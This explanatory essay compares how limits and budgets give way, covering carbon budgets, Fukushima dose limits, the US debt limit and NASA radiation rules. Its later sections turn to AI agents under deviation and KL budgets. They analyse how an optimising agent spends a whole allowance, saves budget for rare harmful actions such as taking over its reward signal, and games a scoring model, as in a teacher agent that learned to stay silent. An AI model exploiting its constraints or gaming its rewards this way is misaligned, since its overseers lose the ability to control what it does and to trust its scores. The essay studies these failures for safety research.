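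Estimates of the remaining budget vary between teams. For January 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) summarises a separate yearly assessment, which gives the figure of 130 billion for 1.5°C on the same date and 1,050 billion for 2°C. The 2°C estimates are nearly equal, but the 1.5°C estimates differ by about a year's emissions.

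The size of the budget also depends on how sure people want to be of staying under the limit. The table gives the second assessment's budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes.

| Chance of staying under the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

At the 2025 emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget for an 83% chance of staying under 1.5°C would have lasted less than nine months. The budget for an even chance of staying under 2°C would last 25 years.

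These percentages allow only for uncertainty about the warming per tonne. Other gases could move each budget up or down by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the central budget for 1.5°C. The estimates assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half and nitrous oxide by about a fifth. If farmers and gas companies do not make those cuts, the CO₂ budget shrinks even if nobody emits extra CO₂.

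### Why the estimate moves both ways

The central estimate of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 to 130 billion at the start of 2026. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in between. Most of the rest of the drop, about 100 billion tonnes, came from better models of aerosols, the fine particles from burning coal and oil that reflect sunlight. As countries clean their air, fewer particles remain to offset warming.

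Revisions can also raise the estimate. In 2018 the IPCC increased its budget for 1.5°C by about 300 billion tonnes because its methods had improved. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimate stayed at 130 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen by less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Small corrections matter more when little of the budget is left. Lowering the estimate of past warming by 0.02°C adds about 44 billion tonnes to the budget, slightly more than a year's emissions.

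Even estimates of past emissions change. Cement slowly reabsorbs some CO₂ from the air, but new research found that it absorbs less than scientists had thought. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), this finding was the main reason the latest report raised its figures for past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year.

In *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018), the climate researcher Glen Peters pointed out that one study's budget allowed 20 more years of current emissions under the 1.5°C limit, while another's was already exhausted. He considered both defensible and urged people to stop looking for a single correct number. The political scientist Oliver Geden had argued in *An actionable climate target* (2016) that net zero emissions would guide policy better than a temperature target. Net zero means that people remove as much from the air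 as they emit. A government can check its own progress towards net zero, and the goal does not change when scientists remeasure the oceans. But a date for net zero does not limit total emissions, since a country that cuts early emits far less by that date than one that waits until the last few years. Telling those two paths apart still requires a budget, even if its size is uncertain.

### Overshoot

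Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". Many plans therefore rely on overshoot, in which the world exceeds the budget and later removes enough CO₂ from the air to bring the temperature back down. The burden of removing it falls mostly on people who had no say in the decision to exceed the budget.

If warming will exceed the limit anyway, governments that refuse to plan for that may drop the limit. A plan sets a maximum temperature and obliges them to bring warming back down. *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*, from the research institute Climate Analytics, makes this case and calculates that a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels and deep cuts in methane could hold peak warming to 1.7°C and then bring it back below 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections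 Global Update* (2026) also warns against defeatism and calls for a return to 1.2–1.3°C by 2100.

Governments have not pledged enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C even if every country keeps every pledge. The United Nations calculates that returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century requires emissions in 2035 to be 45% below their 2025 level. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026), all the measures countries have planned would cut them by 15% at most.

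The amount of carbon dioxide to remove would also be enormous. Lowering the temperature by 0.2°C through removal alone would take about 440 billion tonnes, by the same calculation as before. Removal reduces the cumulative total only once it exceeds remaining emissions. The Global Carbon Project reports that new removal methods, which exclude tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's yearly fossil emissions. That is roughly two million tonnes a year, a rate at which removing 440 billion tonnes would take about 200,000 years. Planting trees removes far more, nearly two billion tonnes a year, but deforestation releases about twice as much. Cutting methane emissions could provide part of the cooling.

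Kevin Anderson and Peters, in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), called relying on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal never works at the necessary scale, later generations will be left with the warming and no remaining budget. Geden and Andreas Löschel, in *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets* (2017), wanted governments to fix in advance how far and for how long the temperature may exceed the target. Without such limits, no one can show that a government has failed, because it can always say that it will meet the target later.

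Removing the CO₂ would not undo all the damage either. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues stressed in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that seas would keep rising for centuries after the temperature came back down. Removal would also not bring back extinct species or people who had died in heatwaves. The cooling is uncertain too. For a small excess, removing a tonne probably cancels the warming from emitting one, but in some models this holds less well for a large excess.

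An AI executor could similarly offer to exceed its cap now and reverse the excess later. The company could reasonably accept this for reformatting a field, if it has tested the reversal. It should refuse for sending a confidential message to the wrong customer, because an apology would not make the customer forget what it said.

### Britain's five-year budgets

No one enforces the global carbon budget. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, the targets do not have to add up to any total, and there is no penalty for missing one. Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008*, by contrast, requires a government minister, the Secretary of State, to set a national budget for net greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period from 2008–2012 onwards, and to keep within it.

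| | Global budget for 1.5°C | British carbon budget |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Nobody | The Secretary of State |
| Renewal window | None | Five years |
| Borrowing from the future | No limit | At most 1% of the next budget |
| Unused amount | No rule | The minister may carry it forward |
| If emissions exceed it | No rule | The minister must report on how to make up for the excess |

The official notes on *Section 17* of the Act call transfers between periods "banking" and "borrowing". Whatever the minister borrows comes off the next budget. The minister may also bank the whole of a surplus, which enlarges the next budget by the same amount. Before any transfer, the minister must consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and take account of advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The minister must make the transfer by 31 May in the second year after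 the earlier period ends.

The penalty for exceeding a carbon budget is mild. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the government to report on how it will compensate for the excess, but Britain has met all three budgets that have ended, so this duty has never applied. Courts have intervened earlier, at the planning stage, where the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting future budgets did not satisfy the Act. Ministers had to write new plans each time.

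### What happened to the surpluses

Britain's carbon budget for 2018–2022 allowed 2,544 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, and the country emitted 391 million tonnes less. There is a case for letting a government keep such a surplus, because it has less reason to emit below its budget if it loses the unused tonnes, and because a tonne of CO₂ does about the same harm in 2027 as in 2022. A strict cumulative budget would carry every unused tonne forward, since only the total matters.

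In *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over*, Forster, then the Committee's interim chair, gave its "unequivocal" view that the government should carry forward none of the surplus. The Committee had always recommended budgets on the assumption that surpluses would lapse. Britain had also set its first five budgets when its 2050 target was an 80% cut in emissions, which it later raised to net zero. Carrying the surplus forward would have preserved a total that was already too generous for the new target.

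The country had also done little to produce the surplus. Most of it came from outside factors, notably a European Union decision about the cap in its emissions trading scheme, according to the copy of the announcement in Specification Online's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024). The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) noted that the pandemic also contributed by shrinking the economy.

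The budget for 2023–2027 is 1,950 million tonnes. With the full surplus it would have been 2,341 million, more than the 2,153 million Britain emitted in the previous five years. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses surplus* reported that, with the surplus, emissions could legally have risen by around 15% from their level at the time.

The government took the advice and announced, ten days before the deadline in May 2024, that it would not carry the surplus forward (*UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*). It had faced the same choice in 2019 over the budget for 2013–2017. The Committee on Climate Change's *Response to decision on carry-forward of surplus emissions from second carbon budget* (2019) welcomed the government's agreement not to use that surplus to weaken later budgets, and repeated that policy had not produced the surplus.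 The question of how to treat changes in measurement stayed open. The official inventory's figures for peatland and its conversion rates for other gases were about to be revised, so recorded emissions could rise without any change in actual emissions.

The British budgets have a limited effect on the global total. The 391 million tonnes that ministers gave up equal little more than three days of the world's CO₂ emissions. The budgets also leave out emissions from making imported goods, so if a factory moves abroad, Britain's counted emissions fall even when the world's total does not.

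Britain will probably have another surplus from the 2023–2027 budget. In 2011 some people, including members of the government, thought this budget so demanding that it needed a later review, and in 2019 the Committee still considered the country off track to meet it. But Parallel Parliament's *Friday 24th May 2024* (2024) records a minister telling Parliament that Britain would emit less than the budget allowed. He left the decision about that surplus to a successor, who has until 31 May 2029 to make it.

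## Raising or redefining a limit that is nearly used up

British ministers gave up their surplus while emissions were well below the legal budget, so the decision required little sacrifice. People more often reconsider a limit when they have nearly used it up and would lose a lot by stopping. They can then allow themselves more in at least six ways.

| How the limit gives way | Case |
|---|---|
| Someone raises the number | Congress added $5 trillion to the US debt limit in July 2025 |
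| Someone remeasures the quantity | JPMorgan's new risk model halved the measured risk of the same positions |
| The window restarts | Japan's nuclear workers began a new five-year dose period in April 2016 |
| Someone splits the account | Japan's nuclear regulator asked to count emergency doses apart from ordinary ones, and the government refused |
| Someone grants an exemption | About 50 specialists at Fukushima Daiichi kept a higher dose limit after it had ended for everyone else |
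| Someone promises repayment | Plans for climate overshoot rely on removing the excess CO₂ later |

Raising a limit and redefining it differ mainly in how easy they are to notice. Suppose the company's executor has used 38 of its 40 points, 20 of them for four misdirected messages, and needs 10 more for delays. If the managers raise the cap to 48, the extra allowance is obvious. If they instead count each misdirected message as 3 points rather than 5, the total drops to 30 and the executor can finish within the original cap of 40.

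### Fukushima in 2011

Before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan limited doses in emergency work to 100 mSv, as much as a nuclear worker may ordinarily receive in five years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, the Prime Minister's Office demanded that the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare raise the limit. Yasui, a ministry official, writes in *Temporary Increase in the Emergency Exposure Dose Limit* (2014) that the ministry saw no alternative and settled on 250 mSv. It published the change the next day and backdated it to the 14th. The Radiation Council, a panel of experts, approved the change. According to Kumai, in *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to 250 millisieverts*, its members decided quickly by email because the old limit could have left the plant short of workers.

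The ministry's *Overview of the outline of the draft Ministerial Ordinance for partial revision* gives two medical grounds. ICRP advised a ceiling of about 500 mSv except for saving lives, and there was no clear evidence of acute illness below 250 mSv. Neither concerns cancer. By the NRC's figure, the change raised the highest added risk of fatal cancer that a worker could legally incur from 0.5% to 1.25%. The medical facts were the same as a week earlier, but sending workers home would now do far more harm, so the ministry accepted more risk to workers in order to protect the lives and property of people living nearby.

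Dose records became less reliable just as the limit went up. The tsunami had damaged many dosimeters, and for the second half of March TEPCO gave each outdoor work group a single one and recorded its reading for every member (Yasui, 2018, *Lessons learned from radiation protection for emergency response and remediation/decontamination work*). The ministry later had the internal doses of 479 workers corrected. According to the final figures in the ministry's *Enforcement of the Ministerial Ordinance for Partial Revision of the Ordinance* (2015), 174 of about 20,000 emergency workers received more than 100 mSv, and six of those also exceeded the new limit.

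On 1 April 2011, the nuclear regulator, NISA, asked the ministry to count emergency doses separately from ordinary ones. NISA expected about 320 workers to pass 100 mSv and 1,600 to pass 50 mSv if the emergency work continued, which would leave other plants short of qualified staff. The ministry refused, because a millisievert has the same effect on health in an emergency as in ordinary work, and because companies could train other engineers. It did let former emergency workers exceed the annual limit of 50 mSv in ordinary work if their five-year total stayed within 100 mSv. The shortage that NISA feared did not occur.

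The government then lowered the emergency limit in stages. From 1 November, the limit for newcomers was 100 mSv again, except for urgent repairs to systems such as reactor cooling. On 16 December, when the government declared the reactors stable, the ministry abolished the exemption. About 50 TEPCO employees who had already received more than 100 mSv, and whose skills were hard to replace, kept the 250 mSv limit until 30 April 2012. TEPCO objected that it could not train new shift supervisors in a few months. According to Yasui, the ministry suggested that TEPCO take the inside of the plant's earthquake-resistant building out of its radiation control area, presumably so that supervisors could keep working there.

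In 2015 Japan made 250 mSv a standing limit for future nuclear emergencies, moving more slowly this time. Yasui (2019), in *Re-establishment of medical and healthcare systems for nuclear emergency workers*, describes five public meetings of experts, a public consultation and reviews by two councils, one of which represented unions and employers. The unions demanded lifetime healthcare in return for the extra risk. The rule came into force in April 2016. The 250 mSv limit applies when specified danger signs appear at a plant and covers only trained emergency staff, and the minister must withdraw it as soon as possible. The ministry justified the limit partly by arguing that the work at Fukushima had been possible within 250 mSv, although six workers there exceeded it.

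The 174 workers also had to account for their extra dose. A new five-year period began in April 2016, and a fresh allowance of 100 mSv would have ignored what they had received in 2011. In the ministry's *Expert Meeting on the Long-term Healthcare etc. of Workers* (2015), the experts proposed spreading what was left of a lifetime total of 1,000 mSv over the years to age 68:

five-year limit = 5 × (1,000 − dose so far) / (68 − age)

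A 45-year-old who has received 600 mSv may receive 85 mSv in the next five years, after rounding down. A 23-year-old with the same dose may receive only 40 mSv, because the remainder has to last longer. Nobody may exceed the ordinary limit of 100 mSv, so the formula reduces a 45-year-old's allowance only after his total dose passes 540 mSv, but a 25-year-old's after it passes 140 mSv.

### The US debt limit

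The US debt limit caps how much the federal government may owe at any time. Repaying debt makes room under the limit, but the debt has nearly always grown. The Congressional Research Service counted 103 changes to the limit between the end of the Second World War and early 2025, 21 of them since 2001. The July 2025 increase was the 104th. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* lists 78 changes since 1960, including times Congress redefined the limit.

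Since 2013 Congress has also suspended the limit eight times. There is no cap during a suspension, and afterwards the limit returns at a level that covers what the government borrowed in the meantime. When the last suspension ended in January 2025, the new limit was $36.1 trillion, exactly the debt at that moment. Within three weeks the Treasury was using "extraordinary measures", accounting manoeuvres that let it keep paying bills temporarily after reaching the limit. The latest change, in July 2025, raised the limit to $41.1 trillion. By early September the debt was about $37.4 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025).

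The debt limit restrains little because it applies after Congress has decided on spending and taxes in other laws. It determines only whether the Treasury may borrow to meet existing obligations. If Congress refuses to raise it, the government defaults, which the Treasury expects would cause a financial crisis. An error-budget freeze is easier to carry out because it stops new releases but still allows repairs. A comparable debt limit would have to stop new commitments instead of payments on old ones.

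The best evidence that the debt limit has restrained anything comes from 2011. In exchange for three increases totalling $2.1 trillion, Congress capped the spending it sets each year and tied the size of the increases to estimated deficit cuts over the next decade (Congressional Research Service, *The Debt Limit Since 2011*). The Treasury concluded that the standoff leading to this deal had weakened economic growth that year. Larger increases postpone the next standoff, but they may also reduce the pressure on Congress to change its budgets. Debt held by the public fell between 1998 and 2001 because the government ran surpluses, not because of the limit. Debt might have grown faster without the limit, though the limit's history gives little reason to think so.

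### NASA's career limit

NASA revised its career radiation limit for astronauts at a time when there was no emergency. Under the old rule, an astronaut's exposure could add at most a 3% risk of death from cancer. Because estimates of that risk are uncertain, NASA applied the 3% limit to the 97.5th percentile of the estimate, so the true risk would very probably be lower. The permitted dose depended on age and sex, ranging from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man.

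NASA (2022) set a new limit of 600 mSv for everyone in a revision of its health standard signed on 5 January. At that dose, the average estimate of risk for a 35-year-old woman reaches 3%. NASA kept the 3% threshold but applied it to the average estimate instead of the top of the range of estimates. This roughly tripled the permitted dose for a 35-year-old woman and raised it by half for a 55-year-old man.

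Unlike JPMorgan, NASA put its new way of measuring risk to an outside committee before adopting it. In the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), the committee supported the change because the average is less sensitive to uncertainty than the extreme, more people can understand it, and a single limit gives women the same chance of long missions as men. But the committee also said that the new limit allowed more harm and seemed to conflict with NASA's duty to keep exposures low. It asked NASA to publish an ethical justification.

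NASA was also planning longer missions, so it had some interest in a higher limit. But if it had only wanted to allow a trip to Mars, which could exceed 600 mSv by up to 150%, it would probably have chosen a higher number. The Canadian, European and Russian agencies all allow 1,000 mSv. NASA relies on waivers for such missions. The committee warned that NASA's chart for explaining the limit to astronauts made waivers look like part of the limit, and asked for a public procedure for granting them.

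NASA did not ask the outside review committee to examine the 3% figure itself, which dates from 1989. The original justification for the figure was a comparison between astronauts and workers in dangerous industries such as mining and farming, which have since become much safer. Those safety improvements favour a lower limit, and the committee urged NASA to commission an independent analysis of it.

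### Why some limits should move

People set limits with incomplete knowledge, so some turn out to be wrong, and others suit ordinary conditions but not a disaster. When the Japanese ministry planned to return to 100 mSv in late 2011, it found that an immediate cut for everyone would force most of the site's supervisors to leave at once. Keeping the limit in March would have protected some workers, but losing those supervisors then could have led to larger releases of radiation and higher doses for other workers and the public.

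More than 99% of Fukushima's emergency workers stayed below the old dose limit of 100 mSv even after it was raised. A higher limit for a few essential workers need not raise everyone's dose if supervisors still try to keep doses down.

A fixed limit also gives people a reason to hide how much they have used, as the subcontractor at Fukushima did with lead plates. ICRP advises that an emergency dose should not compromise a worker's future employment in radiation work, and recommends flexibility when ordinary work after an accident would take someone over the limit. A manager who expects no flexibility later may ask for a much larger limit at the start.

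Much of this flexibility can be planned. Yasui concludes that governments should write the conditions for raising and lowering an emergency limit before an accident, partly to avoid political intervention during one. The conditions have to be clear enough for officials to apply quickly with incomplete information. However, an exception that everyone expects can become the working limit. Planning also cannot cover every emergency, and Kumai reports that even the Radiation Council accepted in its 2015 report that some might require doses above 250 mSv.

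### Telling learning from accommodation

One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the same evidence would have justified it while the budget was still full. Unlike the threat of default, a finding that radiation does less harm than people thought would pass this test. JPMorgan's case against its old model concerned harm, but staff made it while over the limit. The Census Bureau made its last increase in epsilon in response to complaints about accuracy, which privacy protection reduces. Such drawbacks can be a good reason to raise a limit, but whoever raises it for that reason should say that they are accepting more harm. Evidence about harm should also lower limits sometimes. NASA's revision reduced the allowance for the oldest men, but left the 3% limit unchanged even though the case for it had weakened.

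It also matters whether the people who want a limit raised or redefined can do it themselves. Congress both approves the spending and raises the debt limit. NASA both employs the astronauts and sets their limit, so the outside review was valuable even though its scope was narrow. In Japan, the ministry that raised the dose limit did not run the plant. It rejected NISA's request to split the account, although it had given in to the Prime Minister's Office two weeks earlier.

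Reporting the old measure alongside the new one shows the effect of a change. The ministry kept counting workers above 100 mSv, so the public knows there were 174. JPMorgan went back to its old measure only after large losses. NASA's committee asked the agency to show each astronaut the range of risk as well as the average, so a woman considering a long mission could still see the higher estimates that used to determine her limit.

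The ledger should show the extra amount separately but still include it in the total. NISA's proposal would have recorded emergency doses without counting them towards the ordinary limit, whereas the later formula subtracted them from a worker's remaining lifetime allowance. Some designs for AI agents record approved exceptions separately, and these reduce the remaining budget only if they are included in the total. Any promise to offset the extra amount later also depends on such a record. ICRP warns that long accounting periods tempt people to take large doses early because they expect smaller ones later, an expectation that is "not always realised".

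If the company's executor has used 38 of its 40 points and moved half the customer records, stopping may do more damage than finishing. The managers could then reasonably let it use 10 more points, if they make the decision themselves, keep counting a misdirected message as 5 points, and record that the migration used 48 points against an approved 40. The next migration should start with a cap of 40 unless they have learned something that would have justified a higher cap from the start.

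## What an optimising agent does with a permitted deviation

If the managers raise the executor's cap from 40 points to 50, a human contractor might still finish the migration at 43, because nobody rewards him for skipping checks. An agent that maximises its score will use all 50, as long as each extra point still raises that score.

Suppose the company scores its executor on the minutes it saves, and d points of deviation save 12d − 0.1d² minutes. The first point saves about 12 minutes. Later points save less because the executor takes the best shortcuts first. Beyond 60 points, shortcuts lose time.

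| Cap | Points used | Minutes saved | Gain per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 8 |
| 40 | 40 | 320 | 4 |
| 70 | 60 | 360 | 0 |

Economists call the last column the shadow price of the cap and write it λ. At the best plan, λ is never negative, and

λ × (cap − points used) = 0

This condition, complementary slackness, means that either the agent has used its whole budget or another point would be worthless to it. If it leaves 10 points unused, no remaining deviation is worth making. In practice, an agent may also have a few points left because the next shortcut needs more points than remain, or because it cannot find the best plan.

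### Caps on the average

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by rewarding results. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each action a cost, and caps the expected total:

maximise E[Σ reward] subject to E[Σ cost] ≤ B

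This cap applies to the average over many runs. Suppose the approved plan uses no points, while a reckless plan uses 400 and scores higher. With B = 40, the agent can follow the reckless plan in one run out of ten, because its average is then exactly 40, even though each reckless run uses ten times that. A plan that uses 4,000 points would be allowed in one run out of 100. A company that migrates its records only once cannot rely on the average, because its single run could be a reckless one.

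To cap every run, designers can include the remaining budget in the state that the agent observes. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching. It keeps separate balances for tool calls and tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes) and subtracts what each action uses. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, tracks a safety budget the same way and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the balance falls below zero.

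An agent that sees its remaining budget can pass up a poor shortcut early and save the points for a better one. It can also use up whatever is left at the end. With 12 points left before the last transfer, the executor will take any shortcut that uses 12 points or fewer and saves even a minute.

### Year-end spending and unmeasured losses

US federal agencies lose most of the money they have not spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average earlier week, or about 9% of the year's contract spending. The paper's 2010 draft, which used all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, reported a jump at every major agency.

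Liebman and Mahoney also compared quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects, to see whether the rush produced worse projects or agencies were merely saving good ones for last. According to their 2013 working paper, year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to rate below the central value. Their explanation is that agencies hold money back for emergencies. If none occurs, the money will soon be worthless to them, so even a poor project looks worth buying.

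One agency could carry unspent technology money into the next year, and it showed neither the year-end jump in spending nor the drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that rollover could raise welfare by up to 13%. Rollover suits a deviation budget less well, because an executor that saved 30 points on each of three jobs could begin a fourth with 130.

A limit can also lead an agent to take risks that the limit does not measure. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro modelled investors who maximise utility under a cap on value at risk, like those banks set for their trading desks. These investors often held more risky assets than investors without the cap, and their losses were larger when they occurred. Since value at risk ignores the size of the worst losses, an investor can meet the cap by protecting only against moderate ones. Basak and Shapiro proposed a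 limit based on the expected loss instead.

The investors in this result are mathematical ideals, so it does not show that real traders behave this way, but it applies well to an optimising agent. If the executor loses 5 points for every misdirected message, it has no reason to avoid the most damaging recipient.

### A budget in nats

Developers of language models already limit one kind of deviation. They first train a model to imitate text, then use RL to raise its score on some measure of quality while keeping it close to the original. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

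KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original model, or base policy, gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability after RL. The divergence is measured in nats, and a run's total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common method penalises the model by a fixed amount, β, for each nat, but researchers also study how best to use a "KL budget".

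Making an action certain when the base policy would take it with probability p uses ln(1/p) nats of the KL budget. That is 0.69 nats for a coin flip, 10 for an action that the base policy takes once in 22,026 times, and 20 for one that it takes twice in a billion times. The logarithm keeps the budget needed for extreme actions small, since doubling it from 10 to 20 nats allows an action 22,000 times rarer. KL is also an average, so an agent with 10 nats can take a one-in-a-billion action about half the time.

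*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when the base policy only imitates the people developers trust. Suppose those people would never delete a customer's backups, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns deletion a 1% probability. An agent that matches the imitator, and so deletes the backups 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

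Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible score while its divergence from the imitator is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) bits

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the agent's scoring rule, v is the score it aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. One bit is 0.69 nats.

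The proof starts with any program that predicts the people's actions and adds a few lines that make it predict score-maximising actions once E has happened. Until then, both programs make the same predictions, so past data fits them equally well and the imitator has to give the longer one some weight. If the extra lines take 20 bits, such programs hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. After E, the agent can do what they predict for as long as it runs, and its total deviation from the imitator will be at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

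The bound does not depend on how carefully the people behaved. More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, and new ones keep occurring. The agent can imitate people until a new one occurs and save its budget for then.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, which no computer can run. It shows that a high-scoring policy exists, but training may not find it. The policy is dangerous only if a near-perfect score requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues consider that plausible for a very capable agent.

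They still prefer KL to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a cap on that distance, an agent makes only the highest-scoring actions more likely, even if the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. Under a finite KL budget, anything impossible under the base policy at least stays impossible.

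### The teacher who stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text chat. Mixtral, an open language model, served as the base policy and played the student. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, a crude stand-in for good teaching. Each chat lasted 256 tokens and had a KL budget of 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use.

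With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few replies used most of the budget, because after several blank turns Mixtral itself is likely to produce more, so staying silent uses almost none. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget trying to stay silent but could not ensure silence every time.

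Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged from human teachers by more than the 10 nats recorded for it.

They then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. The untrained Mixtral won 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7% with the 20-nat agent. The 10-nat agent won 82.3% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent, so the smaller budget limited the damage.

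Doubling the length of the chat with the same budget halved the average divergence per token. But empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

But a total can also mislead when one deviation affects every later step. Suppose the executor uses one point of its budget to switch off the check for duplicate records. Every later record then goes through unchecked, but no more points are deducted because each step conforms to the new setting. The company would have to deduct points for the affected records as well as for the switch.

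The experiment was small, with only seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one because the agent had not learned to score well. They acknowledge that Mixtral and their training were too weak to show exactly the failure the theorem describes. However, the agent did find a simple behaviour that the base policy would rarely start but readily continue.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose three plausible models put the chance of deleting the backups at 2%, 0.1% and zero. An imitator that averages them gives 0.7%, and the agent can make deletion certain by using about 5 nats of its budget. The pessimistic imitator gives zero, so no finite budget allows deletion. If the plausible models include the correct one, the agent's divergence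 from the people is never greater than the amount recorded in its ledger.

The pessimistic probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper objected that the plan stops working when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another pointed out that people might reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it looked nothing like their own behaviour. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system.

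Cohen has since worked on a design without a KL budget. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything new. If its expected reward falls too low, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that it does not trigger simple new kinds of event before a mentor has. This agent is also an ideal that no computer can run exactly.

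### Giving the agent less reason to spend

A cap allows deviation without penalty until the budget runs out, whereas a per-unit penalty applies from the first unit. In the migration example, a penalty of four minutes per point leads the executor to use 40 points, the same as a cap of 40. The two give different results when the managers misjudge how useful the shortcuts are. In the table, the gain from each successive point is again 0.2 minutes smaller than the last.

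| Gain from the first point | Cap of 40 | Price of 4 minutes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 30 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 12 minutes | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 20 minutes | 40 points | 80 points | 40 points |

A penalty on deviation discourages deviations that gain little, but a large enough gain outweighs it, just as it would outweigh an impact penalty. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token in their chat experiment. The agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all.

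For a KL price of β, the best policy has a known form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain why models exploit faulty scores:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((reward of a − reward of b)/β)

With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an action's likelihood relative to the alternative by 22,026. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that if a cheat and an honest answer earn the same reward, the penalty leaves their relative likelihood unchanged.

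Another remedy is to penalise rare actions more heavily. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that KL cannot. Making an action of probability p certain produces a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. For a one-in-a-billion action, that is about a billion, compared with 20.7 nats under KL. The penalty is also very large for useful but unusual actions.

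Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, directly limits the agent's search for a high score. The agent might draw 1,000 plans from a trusted policy, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. If it keeps a share q of the plans, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Here q is 1%, so the limit is 100 times. Expected harm is also at most 100 times that of the trusted policy, which is reassuring only if that policy was very safe.

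The result has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a maximiser with a budget of 4.6 nats could take a one-in-a-billion action almost a quarter of the time. The agent also has to quantilise over the whole plan. If it separately picks from the top half of its options at each of 40 steps, the bound on how much more likely any plan can become grows to a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

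A company can instead set a target and have the agent stop there. If the company needs to save only 200 minutes, 20 points of deviation are enough. But a 40-point plan also meets the target, so the company has to ask for the plan that meets it with the least deviation.

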